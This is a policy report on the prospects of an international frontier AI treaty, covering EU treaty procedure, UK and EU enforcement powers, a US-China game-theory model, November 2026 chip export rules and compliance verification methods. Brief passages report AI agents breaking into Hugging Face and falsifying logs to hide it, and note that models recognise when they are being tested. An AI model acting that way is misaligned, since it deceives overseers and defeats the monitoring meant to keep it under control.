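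The government may also have trouble agreeing on its own position. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes disagreement within the government about how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising Politico's reporting, also lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight schedule as obstacles. Burnham told MPs that countries might have to start on safeguards before the summit because the technology is moving so fast.

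### How the European Union joins a treaty

The EU is a separate party with its own procedure, set out in Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). For a treaty on AI it would normally go as follows:

1. The Commission, the EU's executive, recommends negotiations. The Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, authorises them and may give instructions. This is the mandate.
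2. The Commission negotiates, usually in consultation with a committee of member states.
3. The Council authorises someone to sign.
4. The European Parliament gives or refuses its consent. It cannot amend the text.
5. The Council adopts a decision to conclude the treaty, and the EU can then ratify it.

The Council can usually take these decisions by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, which did not sign the September call for control of frontier models, could not block such a treaty alone.

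The Commission cannot bypass the Council. In 1991 it signed a competition agreement with the United States without the Council's involvement. France sued, and the Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the Commission had no power to conclude the agreement.

Before the EU concludes a treaty, any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether the text is compatible with the EU's founding treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the EU cannot join unless the parties change the text or the member states change the founding treaties. In 2014 the Court objected to the terms on which the EU planned to join the European Convention on Human Rights, and more than ten years later the EU still had not joined. Even a favourable opinion can take a long time. The Parliament asked in 2019 about a convention on violence against women and got its answer two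 and a half years later.

### The Council of Europe convention as an example

The EU has already taken one AI treaty through the whole procedure, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2022 | The Council authorises negotiations |
| 28 August 2024 | The Council authorises signature |
| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commission proposes that the EU conclude the convention |
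| 23 July 2025 | The Council begins a written vote on asking for the Parliament's consent |
| 11 March 2026 | The Parliament consents |
| 21 April 2026 | The Council concludes the convention |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies |

The process took about three and a half years, including 20 months after signature. Much of that delay was avoidable. No law required the nine-month wait between signature and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), or the wait of seven and a half months between the start of the Council's written vote and the Parliament's consent. The EU also did not have to wait for national parliaments, because it joined alone.

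It could do so under two articles of the TFEU. Article 216 lists the cases in which the EU can make a treaty, and Article 3(2) lists those in which only the EU can. Both lists include treaties that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope, so member states may not make such treaties themselves. Otherwise a government could accept international duties that undermined laws it had already agreed with the other 26.

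The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) applies this test to the AI convention. The convention overlaps substantially with the AI Act, so the Council concluded that only the EU should become a party. Under Article 216(2), the convention will bind the member states once it is in force for the EU, even though none of them has to ratify it.

The Council wants the EU to have 27 votes in the body that will oversee the convention, one for each member state. If the other parties refuse, it wants the Commission to propose letting the member states join as well. In a four-party agreement, the United States and China would probably object to the EU having 27 votes, and the member states might not be satisfied with a single shared vote.

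### Why a broader treaty would probably be mixed

The EU could join the convention alone partly because the convention leaves out national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

An agreement on frontier AI might have to cover military and national security uses. If the four parties capped the size of training runs, China would be very unlikely to accept a cap that exempted the French armed forces, and France would not let the European Commission negotiate for its armed forces. The same problem would arise if inspectors wanted to enter a data centre that did secret work for a government. The EU has no common rules on such matters for the treaty to affect, so the member states would have to accept those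 obligations themselves.

The result would be a mixed agreement, which the EU and its member states both join because each holds part of the legal power needed. Up to 27 countries would have to ratify it, each under its own constitution. In Belgium, the regional parliaments may also have to agree. The Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the EU's mixed trade agreement with Canada, which was signed in October 2016. About ten member states had still not ratified it in 2025.

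A purely civilian treaty might also end up mixed. The AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market but does not limit how much compute they may use, so lawyers could dispute whether a cap on training would affect common rules enough to give the EU sole power. If it did not, the EU and its members would share the power, and the Council could choose whether to involve the member states. The 2026 decision leaves future AI agreements to case-by-case assessment and calls it "of the utmost importance" that member states keep a direct role, so many governments would probably want to join.

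Mixed agreements can take effect quickly. The Paris Agreement on climate change was mixed, but the EU ratified it in October 2016, less than four months after the Commission proposed ratification and before most member states had finished their own procedures. The EU can also apply its part of a treaty provisionally from signature, as it has done with most of the Canadian agreement since 2017.

Another solution is to split the text. In 2017 the Court ruled that the EU could not conclude the whole of a trade and investment agreement with Singapore without its member states. The EU divided the agreement in two, and the trade half took effect in 2019 without national ratifications. For AI, the EU could join a civilian treaty on testing and incidents while the member states considered a separate text on military systems. However, a country could then accept the easy half and never ratify the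 other.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules cover any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider must normally appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact.

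A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that one will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines for the first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

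If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, or hire independent experts to do so. It can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

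The table compares British and EU powers to carry out the duties that a frontier agreement might contain.

| Duty in an agreement | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | No general power | Yes, for models intended for the EU market |
| Report serious incidents | Limited; the cyber security bill may add some power | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Test frontier models | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, for models on the EU market |
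| Cap or halt training | No clear power | No; the Commission can only keep a model off the market |
| Admit foreign inspectors to private data centres | No clear power | No clear power |

The AI Act could therefore implement a treaty on transparency, testing and incidents with almost no amendment. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, which would help if the four parties had to lower it repeatedly. It can also share confidential information with foreign regulators if their governments have suitable confidentiality arrangements with the EU. China could in principle qualify, though European companies would surely object.

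To carry out a treaty that limited training, the EU would have to amend the AI Act or pass a new law. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. It gives the Commission little power over companies that do not sell in Europe. Europe would gain the most from a treaty in these cases, because the treaty would oblige other governments to control those companies.

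### Which of them could join faster?

Britain could join faster than the EU in almost every case. If the treaty took effect on signature, Britain would need no vote, and even with the usual wait it could ratify within two months once any necessary law was in place. Judging by the Paris Agreement, the EU would need at least several months for a treaty it could join alone. A mixed one would take perhaps several years. But joining is useful only if the party can do what it has promised. For an agreement on reporting incidents, the EU could start enforcing the rules on the day it joined, while Britain would probably need to pass a law first.

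Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union would find it very hard to leave an AI treaty. Both withdrew in 2025 from the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in fossil fuels and other energy projects. The British government decided to withdraw without a vote in Parliament, while the EU needed a Council decision and the European Parliament's consent. A British government leaving an AI treaty would still have to get Parliament to repeal any law that implemented it, much as an American president would need Congress to.

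### Pressure from Washington

Britain and the EU both depend on American companies for models and chips, and the US government has shown it may use this dependence. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Chatham House finds that fear of an American backlash has helped push the EU from safety towards competitiveness, and that Britain set aside its promise of regulation to win American investment. Technology companies also lobby Brussels directly, and their spending there rose by over 50% in the four years to 2025, to a reported $175 million.

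Critics of regulation worry that companies will offer their best models elsewhere. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU compared with the United States. This is a real disadvantage, especially when defenders need the newest models to find weaknesses in their own software. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU's rate is four percentage points higher, and the AI Act may account for only part of the difference.

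The United Kingdom and the European Union, however, both face harm from models they did not build. A cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators have not established who was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he also told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A binding agreement would give Britain a legal claim to information about American and Chinese models that it now gets only by asking.

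The EU would gain less on that point, because it can already demand information about models on its market. The United States might also ask it to weaken the AI Act in return for an agreement. If the EU agreed, it would give up rules it can enforce for promises it might not be able to enforce.

American pressure gives Britain and the EU a strong reason to avoid an agreement that Washington opposes. If the United States joined, their dependence on it would instead push them towards signing. Britain would probably follow within months. The EU would very likely want to follow too, but if the agreement covered military AI, it might still be waiting years later for national parliaments to approve it.

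## Why is it hard to bring the United States and China into one regime?

The United Kingdom and the European Union would probably follow the United States into an agreement. Getting the United States and China into the same agreement is much harder, because each would have to hold back its own developers while trusting the other to do the same. A simple game-theory model shows when trust would be enough.

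### A game with two countries

This game is an illustration with invented numbers. Two equal countries each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. If both restrain, each gets 4. If only one races, it gains 10 from its lead and the other loses 2. If both race, each gains 3, since neither gets far ahead.

Racing can also cause a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 100. The chance of this is *p* if one country races and *q* if both do. On average, a lone racer gets 10 − 100*p* and its restrained rival gets −2 − 100*p*. If both race, each gets 3 − 100*q*.

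| Chance of catastrophe | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.05 | 4 | 8 | −4 | −2 | Race, whatever the other does |
| *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.12 | 4 | 0 | −12 | −9 | Do the same as the other |
| *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.16 | 4 | 0 | −12 | −13 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

When the danger is low, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by racing, whether its rival holds back (8 instead of 4) or races (−2 instead of −4). Both therefore race and get −2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

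With *p* at 0.10 and *q* at 0.12, each country prefers restraint to racing if the other restrains, but restraining alone is its worst result. Each will therefore restrain only if it is sure enough that the other will. If the chance of the other's restraint is *r*, restraining has an expected value of 4*r* − 12(1 − *r*) and racing has an expected value of −9(1 − *r*), so restraint is the better choice when *r* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

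If *q* rises to 0.16, a second racer adds so much danger that each country would hold back even if the other raced. A treaty would then only formalize what both would do anyway.

The three cases differ only in the chances of catastrophe, so which problem the two governments face depends on what they believe about the shared danger. Inspections and hotlines can reassure a nervous government, but that solves only the middle case. In the low-danger case, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. Changing its mind would take a penalty of more than 4 for racing alone, and even then the two countries would need to trust each other.

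The governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the United States believes the low-danger numbers and China believes the middle-case numbers. The United States then races regardless of what China does. China expects this and races too, although it would have kept a bargain.

### The leader and the follower

The United States leads China in frontier AI, so any limit on development tends to favour one side. A freeze on chips would keep China in second place, while a common cap on training runs would let Chinese developers catch up.

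Many Americans oppose giving up the lead. McBride and Thierer argue that AI already helps the United States with cyber defence and autonomous weapons, and that accepting formally binding constraints would be foolish. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. But a treaty might stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model in China, which American law cannot do.

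Scholars of international relations would describe much of this as a concern for relative gains, meaning that a government cares how its rival does as well as how it does itself. Suppose each government in the game subtracts half its rival's score from its own. In the middle case, mutual restraint is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, while racing alone is worth 0 + 6 = 6, because the rival scores −12. Racing becomes the best choice again even for a government that is sure its rival will hold back, so reassurance won't help.

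However, 10 of the 12 points the rival loses are its share of a catastrophe that hits both countries. A government that takes no comfort in that share would count only the other 2 points, so racing alone would be worth 0 + 1 = 1, less than mutual restraint. Concern about relative gains is therefore a weaker obstacle when the main danger is a disaster that would badly damage both countries.

The American lead may also be temporary. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Wessner (2026) argues that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. If he is right, the United States has more to bargain with now than it will have later.

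The argument reverses if AI becomes good at improving AI. Rhodium Group considers this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, central to the American debate over technology controls. A six-month lead might then grow instead of shrinking, so the leader would have the most to lose by stopping, and the follower would be most at risk if the leader secretly continued. Duties to test models or report accidents are easier to agree on, partly because they don't change who is ahead.

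### The chip rule of November 2026

Easing export controls is the main thing the United States could offer China, and the controls are one of China's main complaints. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council thinks they upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

The latest dispute is over rented computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in October 2023 it also barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether this covered a data centre in a country such as Malaysia that rented out its chips to a Chinese company. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. Data centres for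 Chinese customers then multiplied in Southeast Asia.

In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls in this way. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit on computing power for Chinese customers, about 760 H100s, applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. A data centre that was already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face export restrictions.

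The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that bought chips for local customers needs a new licence if it later rents too many of them to a Chinese company. Renting through an intermediary counts as well. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made at TSMC or Samsung.

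The limit does not apply to systems that recommend products or posts to users. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so Washington can still approve some Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* points out that the limit applies only abroad, so Chinese companies could move their business to Northern Virginia.

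WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sees signs of a split between US agencies over the rule, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed the bureau to issue it. The law firm also questions whether BIS has the power to regulate computing services, since the bureau had previously asked Congress for a new law on the subject. A successful court challenge would weaken the controls as a bargaining tool.

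Events at Nvidia added to the pressure for a rule. Jensen Huang, who had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier in November. He left after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. American officials suspect her of spying for China, an accusation China's foreign ministry calls groundless. Members of Congress were also accusing the Commerce Department of being too lenient. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as an attempt to calm the outcry without antagonising Beijing too much.

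### How China responded

China objected on 17 November, the day after the rule came out. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against companies in other countries. He said the rule went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

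The commerce ministry went further the same day. It promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing to the United States. Beijing thinks the rule breaks that bargain. American officials complain that Chinese rare earth magnets are not arriving as quickly or in the quantities they expected.

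China has strong ways to retaliate. Its suspension of some rare earth controls expires on 10 January 2027, as Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* notes, and the wider trade truce ends the same day. China could retaliate by letting the suspension lapse. Its promise not to restrict gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers also use, lasts until November 2027.

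Two days after these warnings, Xi met Trump, and China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in the Straits Times, was not surprised, since Beijing was concentrating on the broader relationship. China may be saving its response for the trade talks, or it may expect to persuade Trump to relax the rule.

### Could the United States trade chips for restraint?

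The rule has given the United States more to offer in a negotiation. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Shares in two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, fell by more than 6% after the announcement.

But shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, rose by as much as 9%. Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong, says Chinese chipmakers now have the whole Chinese market to themselves (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Chinese developers still tell Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, that they prefer Nvidia's chips, but he thinks Chinese manufacturers could start to catch up with demand next year. If he is right, the American offer will gradually lose value.

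The United States could bargain over its chip export controls or enforce them firmly to protect its lead, according to Rhodium Group, which thinks something in between is more likely. Both of these strategies make an AI treaty difficult. If Washington trades chips for minerals or farm purchases, it will have fewer left to trade for limits on AI. If it refuses to bargain at all, China has little reason to accept limits on the chips it has.

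The two governments could still reach a modest agreement by keeping chips out of it. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China asked for closer coordination on AI safety without making this depend on the rule, which suggests such an agreement is possible. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested before the meeting that the dispute might affect the AI dialogue, but the two sides could accept a duty to report accidents without settling the dispute. A treaty that limited training, however, would require inspectors to count chips, and both sides would first need to agree on how many China may have.

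### Military uses

Neither the United States nor China wants outsiders to limit its armed forces. McBride and Thierer report that China refused to sign a non-binding blueprint from an international conference on military AI. In February 2026, neither country endorsed the declaration from a later conference in Spain. The AI agreements that governments have concluded, such as the Council of Europe convention and the agreement founding WAICO, exclude defence.

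A military exemption would badly weaken a limit on training. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an army attack other people's software. If a treaty capped civilian training runs but exempted military ones, a developer could do a run above the cap under a defence contract. Each government would suspect the other of doing this and might do it first.

Governments can agree more easily on who makes a military decision than on what armies may build. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up a weapon, so the commitment did nothing to slow the development of military AI.

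### Doubts about the other's word

Recent experience gives each side reason to worry that the other would cheat. The United States has seen smuggled chips and missing magnets, and China has seen a new restriction come less than two months after a friendly summit in Washington.

BIS's reinterpretation of the chip rule could make this distrust worse. The bureau now claims that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies that relied on the bureau's earlier advice may therefore have been breaking the law for three years. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether Washington might reinterpret a treaty in the same way. A clause sending disputes about interpretation to a joint committee would reduce this risk but not remove it.

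Governments do not have to trust each other to make an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other in 1987, but they still destroyed missiles under inspection. In the middle case of the game, each side needs to be only a little over 43% confident that the other will show restraint. Real governments would surely want to be much more confident, and whether monitoring could make them so is partly a technical question.

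Even a modest exchange of information requires care. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful when tension is high, but would last only if both governments protected the sensitive information they received. A report on how an AI agent broke into a network may also describe a weakness the other side could exploit.

### Different dangers

GCSP lists four dangers that officials in both countries recognise: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. But the two governments would have different reasons for acting on each danger.

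Manipulation is probably the hardest subject for a joint rule. An American official might take it to mean foreign propaganda, while a Chinese regulator might include posts that criticise the Communist Party. McBride and Thierer point out that people disagree about what counts as a safe or fair model even within one country. Cyberattacks are also difficult because both governments carry out cyber operations and will want to keep that ability.

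Engineered pathogens are a more promising subject for agreement. Both countries have renounced biological weapons, and neither gains if a terrorist can use a model to help design one. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. Tests of whether a model can help someone engineer a pathogen would be a sensible place to start, although the most detailed ones are dangerous to share.

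Loss of control would threaten both governments equally, which makes it the best reason for a strict treaty. GCSP calls it the most debated of the four and the hardest to define. Trump's public remarks suggest that his view is close to the low-danger numbers in the game. Xi sounds more worried, but he has not accepted a limit that would slow Chinese developers. Both governments could agree that the danger exists without knowing how likely it is, and the game depends on how likely they think it is.

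### Leaders and legislatures

Relations between the two governments currently depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a treaty on AI would need to last much longer.

Congress may interfere sooner. GZERO Media expects members to attach more export controls to the annual defence bill, which will probably come to a vote in December, and to investigate Nvidia in the new year. It argues that Trump and his successor will find it hard to keep good relations with China while restricting its access to chips. If Congress writes the controls into law, the president will lose some of his power to relax them in exchange for Chinese promises.

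Chinese observers have noticed the divisions within the American government. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributes the November rule to political pressure in the United States and a power struggle between departments. Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in this explanation, but WilmerHale also saw a divided government. China risks making a concession to one part of the American government and having another part take back what it got in return.

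Regular contact between officials could make an agreement less dependent on the two leaders. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable if they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The two countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, six days before the leaders met. An AI dialogue in which officials met regularly would be more likely to survive a change of president, though a new president could still abolish it.

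### What the AI agent breaches changed

Nearly 700 AI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's summary of Reuters reporting. Even so, that case and the breach of the Australian health portal seem to have had a limited effect on policy in Washington.

The September accord with American companies includes a promise to monitor models for hacking. The planned incident channel with China could also cover such breaches, if the two governments adopt the trigger that Triolo suggested. But nobody has shown that the breaches led to either agreement. Trump remained reluctant to add guardrails after both breaches, and the new binding rule in November was about chips.

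Beijing has shown even less sign of change. Its calls for human control of AI and its one-hour reporting rule for critical infrastructure predate these incidents. Both intrusions involved an American company's agents, so Chinese officials could treat them as an American failure instead of a shared problem.

In the game, a breach should make both governments raise their estimates of *p* and *q*. But the known damage was small, and a government can expect agents to break into websites often without believing they could cause a catastrophe. A breach that shut down hospitals in both countries would be harder to dismiss.

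### How far can the two go?

Chris McGuire thinks the September summit may have come close to the limit of what the U.S.-China relationship allows. He argues that neither country wants to stop competing, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire supports strict chip controls and welcomed the November rule, so people who want a deal may suspect him of underestimating its chances. But he also thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

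Chatham House is more pessimistic and expects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Nuclear safety provides some support for this, since governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

GCSP is more hopeful, arguing that states rarely begin with a comprehensive system for a new technology, and that the rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical steps. For AI, it suggests testing before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also favours a modest start, in which each country explains how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a small agreement could be built on.

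The United States and China fear that AI rules would deprive them of a decisive military advantage. Countries that agreed on air safety usually had no such fear, which weakens the comparison with aviation. GCSP's argument therefore supports duties to report and test more strongly than it supports limits on training.

Events since September have so far fit McGuire's reading better, because the details of the incident channel were still unclear in mid-November. But two months is a short time for these negotiations, and McGuire's argument is compatible with a written agreement on reporting accidents. Such an agreement would not set either side back in the race, unlike a cap on training, which neither government has shown any sign of being ready to discuss.

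## Could each side check that the other complies?

Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons, with little disruption to the base. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but chips running a forbidden program look the same as chips running a permitted one.

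### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the developer really do what it declared?
- Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
- Are known data centres also doing undeclared work?
- Does anyone have a large cluster of chips that they have not declared?

A country that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the four questions the inspectors were worst at answering, so answering only three of them well would be of little use.

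Simple arithmetic shows whether a declared run obeys a cap on training compute. Finding all the chips and accounting for their time is harder. A high cap is easier to check than a low one, because a secret run that breaks it needs more unexplained chip time. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, which can do about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If inspectors can explain 95% of that, the remaining 5% is about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, enough for six secret runs of 10²⁵ but not for one of 10²⁶.

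A duty to test before release may be easier to check for public models, because anyone can try them, but not for models that a company or an army uses only internally. Inspectors would have to know that the model they tested is the one in use and that no untested model is running elsewhere, so they would still need to find the chips. They would also need good tests, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a reassuring result does not prove that a model is safe.

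Limits on research are the hardest to check. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of these methods with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips, less than one standard server. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. An inspector would also have to judge whether a piece of code was a forbidden advance or ordinary engineering.

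Two things would make research easier to monitor. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test their ideas at larger scale. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. But AI systems already do some of this research, and if they take over most of it, inspectors will have fewer people to question.

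### The six layers

Baker and colleagues reviewed the published research, adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, collected possible verification methods and looked for ways to defeat each one. They also interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations to look for errors and answer technical questions. Their RAND working paper had not gone through formal peer review, and many of the methods it describes do not exist yet.

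The study identifies six "layers", each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself: security features inside AI chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, it would escape all three only one time in eight. In practice the layers are not fully independent, because a government that keeps its engineers from talking weakens both interviews and whistleblowing.

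The table covers these layers and the simpler methods that would support them.

| Method | What it reveals | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a country says it owns and runs | Sites and owners; also weights, data and code if they cover use | Ready for ownership; confidential reports on use need new technology |
| Satellite and power data | Probable large data centres | Location and size | Ready |
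| Chip registers | Who has each chip, and where | Stocks and customers | Partly ready; automatic location checks in about a year |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are there and working | The layout and scale of a site | Ready, if the host agrees |
| Devices on or beside chips | What the chips are running | Potentially everything, without strong safeguards | Under two years for one design, longer for most |
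| Analysis of workloads | Whether declared work explains the chips' time | Code and data, if inspectors rerun the work | Needs years of research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false reports | Whatever staff disclose | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Whatever the spies find | In use |

### Finding the chips

Satellites can identify large data centres by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical lower limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. In the test it relies on, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kind of coolers as hotels and supermarkets. This is a single analysis from public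 sources, so intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might still hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

In 100 days, 10,000 H100s can do about 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Satellites would therefore help to enforce the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, but they would be little help in enforcing the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement.

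Electricity records are another clue, because AI data centres draw power steadily day and night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the inspected country's power companies would have to hand over the records.

Inspectors can learn more by tracing chips through sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres for only 15% of the total. They think further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If these were as powerful as H100s, a single owner of them all could do 34 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

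Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for methods that could work within about a year. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method shows roughly where a chip is without revealing what it is doing, but it fails if someone extracts the digital key that identifies the chip.

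On-site inspectors can get more certain answers, and they don't have to check every chip. If 1% of the chips at a large site were missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random would reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time. Inspectors would also have to check that the equipment works. Prosecutors in an American smuggling case this year allege that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

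*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspections could begin immediately, with cameras to confirm that chips stay where they are. A country that admitted inspectors would reveal the location and size of its data centres, which might help an enemy choose targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

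### Finding out what the chips are doing

Some AI chips already have security features that could be developed to produce a signed log of every program they run. Inspectors would learn more from this than from any other method, but neither the United States nor China would readily trust chips designed by the other. The features also have a poor security record, with Intel counting 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion by Baker and colleagues' figures.

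Separate devices are easier to trust, because both sides can agree on a simple design and attach it to existing machines. Inspectors would compare the readings from taps and sensors with the work the developer declared, and rerun randomly chosen short pieces of it. But full coverage could require millions of devices, and researchers have not worked out how to detect every kind of false result.

A cruder method might be enough for a cap on training. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a small group of chips can run a finished model with little outside traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests severely limiting the connections between small groups of chips, with 128 as an example group size. Engineers could probably add these limits with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need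 to examine the equipment but not the code.

The same report estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods it covers need years of research. Baker and colleagues found that as of early 2025 hardly anyone was working on most of the specific problems, although one family of devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States speed up this work.

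### Asking people and watching from outside

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and many people who work on a frontier model could act as witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254. An engineer can report a secret training run without handing over any code, and the two sides can limit interviews to an agreed list of questions.

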